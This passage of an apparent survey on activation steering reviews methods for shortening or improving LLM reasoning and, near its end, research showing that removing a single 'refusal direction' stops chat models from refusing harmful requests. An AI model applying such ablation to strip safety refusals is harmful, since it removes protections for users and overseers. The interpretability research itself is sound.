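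They set the strength with a formula instead of a search. It limits the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities, a measure that is zero when the two are identical. If the later layers respond almost linearly, the limit is

α = 2√ε / a

Here ε is the largest divergence allowed, set to 0.001, and a is how much the token scores change per unit of α. If a were 0.2, for example, α would be about 0.32. The limit applies to each token separately, so small changes can still add up over thousands of tokens.

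They tested the method on MATH-500 and GSM8K with distilled 7B and 8B models and QwQ-32B. Responses became 34–67% shorter, and accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. They also report that the 8B model ran 2.73 times as fast on MATH-500, which is hard to explain. Its responses there were only 34% shorter, and that alone would make it about 1.5 times as fast.

In the conference version of the paper, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) trained the vector on 100 pairs and built the KL limit into the training. They report up to 69.4% fewer tokens at the same accuracy in tests on five benchmarks with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. *Steering Large Reasoning Models Towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* replaces the single vector with a learned nonlinear map from wordy to concise hidden states, so the change depends on the input.

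### What else is in the direction?

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, argue that a raw mean-difference vector is too noisy for strong steering. They had each model answer thousands of mathematics questions five times. They kept the questions on which all five responses ran past 16,000 tokens with many words such as "wait", and those on which all five stayed under 1,000 tokens with none. The difference between the average hidden states gave a direction, and they removed a share α of each hidden state's component along it:

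h′ = h − α(v̂·h)v̂

On MATH-500, the distilled 7B model's responses became shorter as α rose, but the reduction levelled off, and above α = 1.5 the responses grew longer again. Asked which power of 4 equals 8, the model wrote a 1 followed by an endless row of zeros.

Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to sampling error. An average of 100 hidden states is slightly wrong in each of its thousands of dimensions, and these errors add up. Ten principal components account for over 70% of the hidden states' variance, so Manifold Steering keeps only the part of the vector that lies along the leading components. If hidden states varied only in their first number, it would turn the vector (2, −1) into (2, 0). At α = 0.5, the cleaned vector cut tokens by 77%, but accuracy had dropped by then, so Huang and colleagues used α = 0.3 for this model.

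Noise may be only part of the explanation. At α = 1 the method removes the component along the direction, and at α = 1.5 it reverses the component's sign, which could damage the model even if the direction were perfect. The two sets of hidden states also differ in ways other than overthinking. The overthinking states come from partway through a long response, just after a word such as "wait", while the concise ones come from the end of the prompt.

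Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Steering*, suspect that the reflection direction also contains ordinary reasoning. To compute the direction, they subtract the average hidden state of non-reflective passages from that of reflective ones and clean the result with principal components. They then remove the part along the average of all the hidden states, a rough stand-in for reasoning in general. The principal components step alone did not reduce the direction's overlap with this average, which was 0.033 in the raw direction, 0.039 after that step and 0.0004 after the removal.

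Reflection Steering acts only on layers where a small trial showed that it steadily reduced reflection without causing loops. In the main tests, it removes 30% of the component along the direction. The share removed can't exceed 100%, so the method never reverses the component. The researchers tested each part of the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, using 198 GPQA questions.

| Version | Change in tokens | Accuracy |
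|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | – | 70.7% |
| Full method | −20.9% | 70.7% |
| Without principal components | −15.8% | 71.2% |
| Without deleting the average | −43.4% | 67.2% |
| Steering all candidate layers | −22.1% | 66.7% |
| Adding a vector instead of removing one | +27.8% | 69.2% |

The version that did not remove the average saved twice as many tokens but got about seven more questions wrong. This suggests that some of the largest savings come from suppressing useful reasoning.

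### Steering towards more reasoning when needed

A model can also stop too soon and give a wrong answer that further reasoning would have corrected. Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning with Balanced Thinking*, call this underthinking and argue that methods for shortening reasoning often cause it. Their method, ReBalance, uses one vector to lengthen or shorten reasoning as needed.

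It relies on the model's confidence at each step, where a step is a paragraph of reasoning. Confidence is the geometric mean of the highest next-token probability at each position. For a step of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, it is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Low confidence that varies between steps counts as overthinking, and steadily high confidence counts as underthinking. From 500 MATH problems, Li, Tu and colleagues computed

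v = mean(overthinking) − mean(underthinking)

and rescaled it to length 1. At the first token of each step, the method adds a multiple of v if recent confidence is above a threshold and subtracts one if it is below. The size of the multiple depends on the distance from the threshold and on how much confidence has varied.

On MATH-500, subtracting a fixed multiple of v saved tokens but lowered accuracy, while adding one raised accuracy and made responses longer. At a strength of +3, QwQ-32B wrote 147% more tokens. With the adaptive strength, accuracy rose or stayed the same in all 24 combinations of four models and six mathematics tests, and the models used 3–35% fewer tokens.

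In the same tests, SEAL lowered accuracy in 14 of the 24 combinations. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, the 1.5B model's accuracy fell from 41.2% to 32.7%. These tests come from a paper introducing a competing method, but they cover harder problems than the original SEAL experiments.

ReBalance's gains depend on the rule it uses to adjust steering strength. On GPQA, the standard rule raised the 1.5B model's accuracy by 4.6 points, while four alternative rules raised it by 0.1 to 3.6 points. The unsteered model scored 17.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it probably often failed to give a usable answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from finishing more responses.

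### Fine-tuning on steered reasoning

Steering can also produce training data for a model that then needs no steering. *S3-CoT* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added requests for long or short reasoning to the same questions and took the mean difference between the resulting hidden states. Subtracting this vector at several strengths made each model write solutions of different lengths to GSM8K training problems. Each model's solutions keep its usual style because it wrote them itself.

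One version of the method keeps only solutions with the correct answer. Another needs no answer key and keeps a problem only if its solutions of all lengths reach the same answer. For a distilled DeepSeek 7B model, the second version kept 5,655 of 6,838 problems, and 99.9% of the answers were correct. For Llama 3 8B, it kept only 517 problems.

Du and colleagues then fine-tuned each model with LoRA, using one prompt for short reasoning and another for its original reasoning. They started with solutions nearly as long as the originals and gradually added shorter ones. Training only on the shortest solutions saved more tokens but lowered accuracy substantially.

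The table gives averages over GSM8K, MATH and two competition tests, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, for the version that checks answers.

| Model | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 673 | 522 | 54.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 755 | 564 | 37.5% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 6,564 | 5,487 | 81.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning version | 9,762 | 7,899 | 92.6% | 91.0% |

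The two ordinary models became more accurate, while the two reasoning models lost some accuracy. The Qwen3 model's largest drop was on the hardest test, AIME 2024, from 82.2% to 76.7%. The DeepSeek model's score on that test did not change, and its largest drop was on GSM8K, from 93.3% to 91.2%. Du and colleagues describe this slight loss in reasoning models as an open problem for existing methods generally.

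### Does accuracy really stay the same?

The largest savings are not typical. The table covers the main tests of each steering method and weights every combination of model and test equally. The ReBalance and Manifold Steering rows cover only mathematics.

| Method | Combinations | Largest saving | Average saving | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL, greedy decoding | 9 | 50% | 24% | +0.3 to +11.0 |
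| Azizi and colleagues, 2025 version | 6 | 67% | 52% | −0.1 to +0.4 |
| Manifold Steering | 16 | 71% | 33% | −3.4 to +16.7 |
| ReBalance | 24 | 35% | 18% | 0 to +10.0 |
| Reflection Steering | 6 | 26% | 17% | −2.1 to −0.1 |

Many of the largest token savings come from easy tests. Manifold Steering saved 41–71% of tokens on GSM8K but only 11–22% on AIME 2024. The 2025 method of Azizi and colleagues has the best average, but its tests were GSM8K and MATH-500, where the unsteered models already scored 89–97%.

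Token limits can make steering appear to improve reasoning. A response that reaches the limit usually counts as wrong, so a steered model may score higher just because it finishes within the limit. Huang and colleagues used a limit of 16,384 tokens. On AIME 2024, Manifold Steering raised the distilled 8B model from 33.3% to 50.0%, while SEAL and a method that stops the reasoning early both raised it to 46.7%. Such similar gains from three methods suggest that the unsteered model was running out of tokens or scored low by chance.

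Reflection Steering limited responses to 32,768 tokens and S3-CoT used a limit of 65,536, and neither found a gain in accuracy for reasoning models. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram mention that some responses exceeded the token budget but don't give its size.

Many of the differences are also small compared with the variation between experiments. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a gain of 10 points is three problems. With random sampling, the unsteered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored from 76.4% to 82.8% on MATH-500 in different papers. The ReBalance paper gives the same Manifold Steering results that Huang and colleagues had published, but different unsteered results. Manifold Steering's 78.6% on MATH-500 was therefore a gain over the unsteered score of 76.4% that Huang and colleagues measured, but looks like a loss compared with the 79.6% in the ReBalance paper.

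Some researchers also tuned their methods on the test problems. Huang and colleagues chose the steering strength for their 7B model on MATH-500, and Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram took their 50 example problems from the same benchmarks they tested on. The source of the examples probably mattered little, since a vector built from GSM8K problems gave 88.8% accuracy with 1,631 tokens on MATH-500, compared with 89.0% and 1,543 tokens for a vector built from MATH-500 itself.

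*Reflection Steering* contains the most careful test of whether steering can shorten reasoning without reducing accuracy. The method cut Qwen3-30B-A3B's token use on MATH-500 by 21.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.9%. A statistical test supported an accuracy difference of less than one point. On GPQA, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 70.4%, and the same test could not rule out a loss of more than four points.

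The researchers had chosen the strength after seeing these results, so they fixed all the settings and tested the method on 500 new MATH problems. It again saved 21% of tokens. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points, but the loss could have been as large as 1.7 points, so they could not rule out a loss of more than one point, as they had aimed to do.

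## Can steering make a model solve more problems?

Steering can raise a base model's accuracy a lot, sometimes almost to the level of the reasoning model trained from it. The largest gains come from vectors trained with gradients, though part of those gains comes from better formatting or less random output. Vectors calculated from a model's own hidden states usually add at most a few percentage points. Most tests use math problems and open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

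### A base model steered by its reasoning model

Reasoning training could improve a base model by teaching it new kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result, or by teaching it when to use steps it can already produce. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two effects with a hybrid model, in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model determines when to steer it and towards which kind of step. If the hybrid scores nearly as well as the reasoning model, the base model could probably already produce the steps.

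They built the hybrid in three stages:

1. The reasoning model wrote solutions, and the researchers averaged its hidden states over each sentence. A very small SAE, with 5 to 15 features instead of the usual thousands, sorted the sentences into categories. A language model then named each category from example sentences.
2. The researchers ran the base model over the reasoning model's text and found the positions where the two models would choose different next tokens. The SAE assigned each of these positions to a category. Training then adjusted one vector per category, along with a small network that sets the steering strength, to make the steered base model predict the reasoning model's token.
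3. During generation, the hybrid compares the two models' next tokens. If they match, it writes that token. If they differ, it steers the base model, about 37% of the way through its layers, with the vector for the SAE's most active category.

Using so few features made the categories stable. When the researchers retrained one SAE five times with different random seeds, about 93% of the features matched between runs, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large SAEs.

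### How much of the gap does the hybrid recover?

The main measure is the gap recovered, the share of the accuracy difference between the base model and the reasoning model that steering closes:

gap recovered = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On GSM8K, for example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.5%, the hybrid 90.7% and the reasoning model 93.4%. The hybrid closed about 88% of the gap between the other two models (19.2 of 21.9 points).

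Venhoff and colleagues tested nine pairs of models. In four pairs, the reasoning model was an Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) model, trained from a Qwen2.5 base model by reinforcement learning alone. Four others used DeepSeek's distilled models, which learned by imitation. The last used QwQ-32B, whose training combined both methods. The table shows how much of the gap was recovered on GSM8K, MATH-500 and another 1,000 MATH problems.

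| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | Reinforcement | 83% | 95% | 107% |
| ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| ORZ-7B | Reinforcement | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| ORZ-32B | Reinforcement | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Imitation | −3% | 6% | −9% |
| R1-Distill-8B | Imitation | −3% | 1% | −6% |
| R1-Distill-14B | Imitation | 22% | 18% | 15% |
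| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation | 32% | 15% | 13% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 29% | 14% | 16% |

The average is 76% for the models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for the distilled models, but that figure matches the table only if the average includes QwQ-32B. The four distilled models alone average about 8.5%.

The three largest pairs make the clearest comparison because they share a base model, Qwen2.5-32B. It scored about 61% on MATH-500 without steering. It reached 81.8% with vectors and timing from ORZ-32B, but only 66.4% with those from the distilled model and 66.3% with those from QwQ-32B. All three reasoning models scored between 95% and 99%, so the difference is not due to one of them being much weaker.

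Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while imitation also teaches new steps. They suggest that larger distilled models show more recovery because larger base models can already do more of what their teacher does.

The 76% average combines different results for smaller and larger models, however. On the two sets of MATH problems, the hybrids recovered an average of 93% of the gap for the two smaller ORZ models but only 52% for the two larger ones. About half of the larger models' improvement on these harder problems is therefore unexplained. The percentages for the smallest models are less stable because their gaps are small. ORZ-0.5B, for example, scored only 9.3 points above its base model on MATH-500. The comparison may also have favoured the hybrids, because they used greedy decoding while the reasoning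 models sampled their answers.

The distilled models' scores are hard to reconcile with other work. R1-Distill-1.5B scored 93.4% on MATH-500 with a limit of 2,048 tokens, whereas other papers report 76–83% for the same model when it samples its answers. If its true score were 80%, steering would have recovered about 12% of the gap instead of 6%, still far below the 83% recovered for the ORZ model of the same size.

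### Which parts of the hybrid matter?

The hybrid receives a lot of information from the reasoning model, including every position where the base model is about to write something different. This information might raise accuracy even if the vectors had nothing to do with reasoning. To test this, Venhoff and colleagues replaced one part of the method at a time for ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap for both models, averaged over GSM8K and MATH-500.

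- **Random category.** Choosing among the trained vectors at random recovered 20–28% of the gap.
- **Random vectors.** Using random directions of the same length, but with the right category and timing, made the models worse than their base models, with recovery of −28% and −13%.
- **Strength only.** Randomising both the directions and the categories, so that only the predicted strength was meaningful, gave −8% and −1%.
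- **Random positions.** Steering at random tokens gave −8% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger one.

Knowing where the models disagree or how strongly to steer is therefore not enough. The hybrids for the ORZ models also steered only about 5–12% of tokens, with at most 15 different vectors, which leaves little room to pass on complete answers.

These tests don't settle why recovery is so low for the distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their way of training vectors may fail to capture what distilled models learn by imitation. Training the vectors also worked less well for these models, since the steered base models remained worse at predicting the reasoning model's tokens. A distilled model copies its teacher's wording as well as its reasoning, and part of the problem could be that a few vectors can't reproduce that wording, even if the base model can already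 carry out every reasoning step.

### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

The hybrid runs the reasoning model alongside the base model, so it is useful for research but not for saving compute. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, had already trained steering vectors that need no reasoning model. They added a vector to the residual stream after each layer, froze the model's weights and trained the vectors by reinforcement learning. For Llama-3.1-8B, this means training about 131,000 parameters instead of 8 billion.

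Each attempt at a problem earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. In the version of the method that the group describes in later work, training weights each attempt by its advantage:

advantage = reward − average reward on the same problem

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so training adjusts the vectors to make the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

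Sinii and colleagues compared the vectors with LoRA and full fine-tuning, using the same rewards. The table gives accuracy when the training and test problems came from the same dataset.

| Model | Test | Base | Vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
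| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7% | 65.3% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8% | 22.1% | 24.3% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5% | 50.8% | 50.4% | 52.4% |

The vectors came within 7 points of full fine-tuning in every case and beat it once. They also sometimes transferred better. For example, after training on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 48.7% on MATH with the vectors and 40.8% with full fine-tuning. Sinii and colleagues suggest that training so few parameters makes overfitting less likely.

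The near-zero base scores exaggerate the improvement in reasoning. An answer counted as correct only if the model put it in a LaTeX box, and a base model may solve a problem without doing so. In Venhoff and colleagues' tests, the same Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 51.9% on GSM8K before any further training. From that baseline, the vectors added about 22 points instead of 73, which is still roughly 80% of the gain from full fine-tuning. The two papers tested and graded the model differently, so this comparison is inexact.

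### What can a single layer do?

Vectors at every layer can interact, so it's hard to know what any one of them does. A follow-up paper, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), trained one vector at one layer at a time. It tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six mathematics benchmarks and averaged the scores.

| Setting | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
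|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, random sampling | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Unsteered, greedy decoding | 24.8% | 21.5% |
| Vector at the last layer only (Qwen) | 29.4% | – |
| Vector at a well-chosen layer | 40.1% | 24.7% |
| Vectors at every layer | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8% | 26.4% |

A single vector can therefore achieve most of the gain from full fine-tuning, but the result depends on the layer. Steering at two of Qwen's later layers reached only about 21%, which the researchers traced to how the next layer rescales its input.

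The table also shows how much of the gain comes from making the model less random. The trained models sampled their answers, so they should be compared with the first row. Switching the untrained model to greedy decoding gave about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning on Llama, and about a third on Qwen. With greedy decoding, several single-layer vectors matched the vectors at every layer, so one reason they fall short under sampling is that they leave the model's choices too random.

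A last-layer vector can only change the scores of the next tokens, and the one for Qwen mainly promoted "To" as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. On Llama, the equivalent word was "Step". With greedy decoding, adding that word worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector also disturbs every later token.

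Not all the vectors choose an opening word. The vector at Qwen's second-to-last layer also promoted words such as "calculations" over "solution", as well as the symbols that start comments in Python code. It worked mostly through the last feed-forward block and hardly changed the attention pattern. Vectors at earlier layers had larger effects on accuracy, but the researchers could not trace them to a single mechanism. The changes they caused in later layers were nearly at right angles to the vectors trained for those layers, so an early vector does not simply turn into a later one.

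The researchers also applied sets of vectors trained on one model to a related model. Vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the chat version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 74%. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B worse, so a shared architecture does not guarantee that vectors trained on one model will help another.

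### Is this steering or very small fine-tuning?

Training steering vectors with rewards is both steering and fine-tuning. As in other steering methods, the vectors are added to the model's activations and the original weights stay the same. But adding a constant vector is equivalent to changing a bias term, and these vectors come from the same reward-based training as a fine-tuned model. Sinii and colleagues compare their method to BitFit, an earlier form of fine-tuning that updates only the bias terms. LoRA goes a step further than a constant vector because its corrections depend on the input.

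A mean-difference vector is computed from hidden states that the model already produces, so if adding it raises accuracy, the model must already have represented something useful in that direction. A trained vector can point in any direction that helps, so a gain from one shows that a small change is enough to raise accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about what the model had learned beforehand.

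Sinii and colleagues' claim that their vectors only amplify existing abilities is a working assumption. Training vectors at all layers together can change how each layer responds to the others, and the method does not prevent this from producing new behaviour. The better argument for their claim is that the vectors have little capacity to store new mathematical methods, because the same 131,000 numbers apply to every token of every problem.

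### Vectors calculated from correct answers

In *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025) tried to raise accuracy without training any vectors. They collected the model's hidden states on tasks it had solved and, for contrast, on either tasks it had got wrong or strings of 75 random letters. They then applied PCA to the differences and added the resulting direction at the middle layer.

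Steering made two small Pythia models slightly better at completing sentences with the right person's name. It also improved Mistral-7B-Instruct on simple deductions from the bAbI dataset and on GSM8K. In one GSM8K problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. The unsteered model answered 2.5, while the steered model first worked out that the white fibre was 1 bolt and then correctly answered 3.

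The improvement on GSM8K occurred at negative strengths, such as −2.6 in this example. This may not mean that steering away from successful reasoning helps, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. PCA on paired differences can also discard the average difference between good and bad examples. If the contrasting examples are random letters, the direction might represent readable text more than correct reasoning. A vector from bAbI raised GSM8K accuracy about as much as one from GSM8K itself. Højer and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared reasoning process, but a general direction for readable text could have the same effect. Accuracy also fluctuated as the strength changed, so the highest accuracy probably overstates the benefit.

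In *Unlocking General Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead contrast long chains of thought with ordinary ones. They report that models represent long reasoning as a general ability, distinct from ordinary step-by-step answers, but that transferring it to a new field also requires representations specific to that field. Their method, GLoRE, uses both the general and the field-specific representations to make a model reason at length without fine-tuning.

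### Reasoning or remembering

In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that separates questions that require reasoning from those that only require recalling a fact. GPT-4o rated questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by how much reasoning they needed. The researchers also used GSM8K and its multilingual version as reasoning questions, and trivia and Chinese humanities questions as memory questions. They applied the mean-difference method to the hidden states at the last token of each question, with the reasoning questions as positive examples, to get a vector v.

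A question's position along the direction v correlated strongly with GPT-4o's rating of it, with a rank correlation of 0.84 on Llama-3-8B. Programming tasks, which need both reasoning and memory, fell near the middle.

Hong and colleagues then added v for reasoning questions and subtracted it for memory questions. They tuned the strength on separate validation questions. All four models were base models. The table shows accuracy before and after steering.

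| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, memory | PopQA (trivia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.2 → 33.5% | 49.0 → 53.1% | 41.1 → 48.3% | 33.4 → 35.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.2 → 44.7% | 61.9 → 63.5% | 37.5 → 50.1% | 29.2 → 30.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.8 → 21.7% | 35.1 → 36.2% | 37.8 → 43.6% | 30.1 → 30.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11.3 → 16.5% | 11.5 → 12.3% | 19.4 → 25.0% | 19.2 → 20.1% |

Most of the large gains are on MMLU-Pro, while the average gain on GSM8K is only about 2 points. Steering this way also requires knowing the type of question in advance.

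Less reasoning can help because reasoning can introduce errors. For example, when Llama-3-8B was asked how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times higher, it calculated that the wavelength would be a quarter as long and wrongly answered that the speed would also fall to a quarter. When steered towards memory, it answered that the speed of sound doesn't depend on frequency.

The researchers also suppressed the reasoning direction on GSM-Symbolic, which consists of GSM8K problems with changed numbers and details. Accuracy fell more than it did on the original problems. This fits the idea that models have partly memorized GSM8K from their training data and depend more on the reasoning direction when the numbers are new.

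*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same steering approach to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions about idioms in 18 languages. Steering towards either memory or reasoning helped a little, but steering towards memory often helped slightly more. With vectors from MMLU-Pro, Qwen gained an average of 0.78 points when steered towards memory and 0.41 when steered towards reasoning. Llama gained 0.40 and 0.38 points, respectively.

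Almheiri and colleagues suggest that a model uses memory to recall an idiom's possible meanings and then uses reasoning to choose between them. The evidence for this is thin. They tried 15 or more layers and reported the best one for each language, task and direction. Most languages had only 100 to 300 idioms, so picking the best layer each time could produce gains this large by chance.

### Steering when the reasoning is likely to fail

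A vector that helps with one problem may hinder another, so some methods try to steer only when the model's reasoning is going wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Mitigating Reasoning Drift in Large Language Models*, analysed thousands of chains of thought and found that models often get stuck in a flawed pattern of reasoning, which they call reasoning drift. Some of these patterns are common to many models and others are specific to one. They calculate a set of vectors in advance from contrasting transitions between reasoning steps, and apply them during generation to move the model out of a flawed pattern. They report higher accuracy, including on tasks unlike those used to build the vectors.

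*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) steers a small number of neurons in the feed-forward blocks. Dong, Yan and colleagues sampled right and wrong solutions to the same problems and compared each neuron's average activation between the two. They kept only neurons whose average was positive for right solutions and negative for wrong ones, or the reverse, and ranked them by the size of the difference. Steering about 50 neurons, or 0.03% of the total, worked best. The method steers only when a separate classifier predicts, from the model's activations on the prompt, that the answer will be wrong.

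On Qwen3-1.7B, steering raised accuracy from 47.8% to 60.9% on AIME 2024 and from 40.9% to 54.5% on AIME 2025. These percentages correspond to test sets of 23 and 22 problems, so the steered model solved only three more problems on each. Steering random neurons made the model solve three fewer on each, which shows that a disturbance can easily change a few answers.

The larger tests are better evidence. On an extended AIME set, apparently of 150 problems judging by the percentages, accuracy rose from 47.3% to 52.7% on Qwen3-1.7B and from 68.7% to 76.7% on Qwen3-4B. Gains on MATH-500 and GSM8K were about 1 to 2 points. Steering neurons chosen on AIME problems also raised accuracy on programming tasks by about 1 to 4 points. This suggests that the neurons are not specific to mathematics, though they might reflect something as general as the model's confidence. Without the classifier, the method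 solved one fewer AIME 2024 problem and two fewer AIME 2025 problems, so the classifier may help, but these differences are too small to be sure.

### Steering several attempts towards progress

Developers can also let a model attempt a problem several times and use a separate checker to pick the best answer. This works only if at least one attempt is correct. According to *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026), reasoning training improves a model's first attempt but makes its attempts more alike, so extra attempts help less. The paper's method, SPS, is designed to make the attempts both different and productive.

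To build its vectors, they had the model solve 200 mathematics problems and looked at the start of each new paragraph. They kept the 20% of positions where the model was least certain which token to write next. At each of these positions, the model wrote 32 possible next paragraphs, and an LLM judge marked which ones made progress. Each useful paragraph gave a direction:

δ = its average hidden state − mean of the paragraphs without progress

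The researchers grouped the positions by their hidden states, then grouped the directions within each group to get a set of vectors for each kind of situation. When the model becomes uncertain on a new problem, SPS finds the most similar group and picks one of its vectors at random, so that different attempts go in different directions. The steering strength, α, is the percentile of the model's uncertainty relative to the positions in the original solutions. If the model is less certain than at 90% of those positions, α is 0.9.

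The table shows the average scores of Qwen3 models on six mathematics benchmarks, before and after steering. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single attempt, and pass@4 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.1 → 53.1% | 61.1 → 69.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9 → 69.7% | 72.4 → 79.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.6 → 71.0% | 75.2 → 81.9% |
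| Qwen3-14B | 70.6 → 74.6% | 78.6 → 84.4% |

These gains come on top of the reasoning training the models had already had. Three of the six benchmarks are competitions with 30 problems each and count as much as the larger ones. On MATH-500, pass@4 rose by only about 1 point, but there was little room to improve. The gain in pass@4 is useful only with a checker that can recognise the correct attempt.

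Matching the vectors to the situation was the most important part of the method. Without it, pass@4 fell by up to 5% in relative terms. This fits Shafran and Geva's finding that the best direction for a concept depends on the context. Zhang and colleagues tested only Qwen3 models, so SPS might work less well on others.

### Does reasoning training add abilities?

Much of the steering evidence favours the view that reinforcement learning brings out abilities the base model already has, although the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and similar models described self-reflection and sudden insights as abilities that emerge from this training. Ward and colleagues derived their backtracking vector from a base model, and Sinii and colleagues trained vectors that gave base models most of the benefit of full fine-tuning. Venhoff and colleagues propose a middle position, that whether training adds abilities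 depends on the method, with imitation adding more than reinforcement learning.

But choosing when to use each step may be a large part of reasoning ability, and in the hybrid, the reasoning model determines this at every token. A student who knows every technique in a textbook can still fail an exam by choosing the wrong ones. The hybrid therefore supports the claim that the base model has the steps, but not the stronger claim that it could already reason as well as the trained model.

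The evidence also comes from fairly modest reinforcement learning on mathematics. Longer training on harder problems could produce new steps that no short list of vectors would reproduce, and the lower recovery for the larger ORZ models on MATH is compatible with this. A direct test would use problems that the base model never solves in hundreds of attempts. If adding a vector made the model solve them, it probably already had the ability, but ordinary sampling didn't reveal it. The average accuracies that Sinii and colleagues and Venhoff and colleagues report don't show whether this happens, because the averages combine such problems with ones that the base model already solves occasionally.

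## What has steering shown about how models refuse?

Adding a single vector can make a chat model refuse almost any request, including harmless ones. Many different vectors have this effect, and they appear to share a common core. Judging a request harmful also seems partly separate from refusing it. Some newer methods steer only when a request looks harmful, and the best of them hardly changes responses to harmless requests. Most of the experiments use open chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

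### A two-sided test

The claim that one direction controls refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families. For each model, they used the mean-difference method to get candidate vectors from harmful and harmless instructions, then kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing other behaviour least.

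They tested whether adding the direction makes a model decline requests it would normally answer (sufficiency) and whether removing it stops the model from declining (necessity). Both held in all 13 models.

To test whether the direction was sufficient to cause refusal, Arditi and colleagues added it while the models answered 100 harmless instructions. The models seldom refused these instructions without steering, but adding the direction made them refuse. For example, Gemma 7B listed three physical benefits of yoga when asked without steering, but with steering it declined and wrote that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

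The test examines one direction at a time, so other directions might also pass it. It is also unclear what the vector represents. The models refused the harmful instructions but not the harmless ones, so the vector could represent harm, refusal or both. The yoga answer is consistent with all three, since the model both declined and described yoga as dangerous.

### Other directions that control refusal

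In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues used gradients to train further directions that control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models while leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged. A trained direction made models refuse harmful requests more often than the mean-difference vector did at the same level of over-refusal.

They then searched for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. The regions have the shape of a cone:

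r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0

The vectors b₁ to bₙ are at right angles to each other, and n is the dimension of the cone. The coefficients λ can't be negative because subtracting one of the vectors would work against refusal. For example, if b₁ is (1, 0) and b₂ is (0, 1), the cone contains (3, 1) but not (2, −1).

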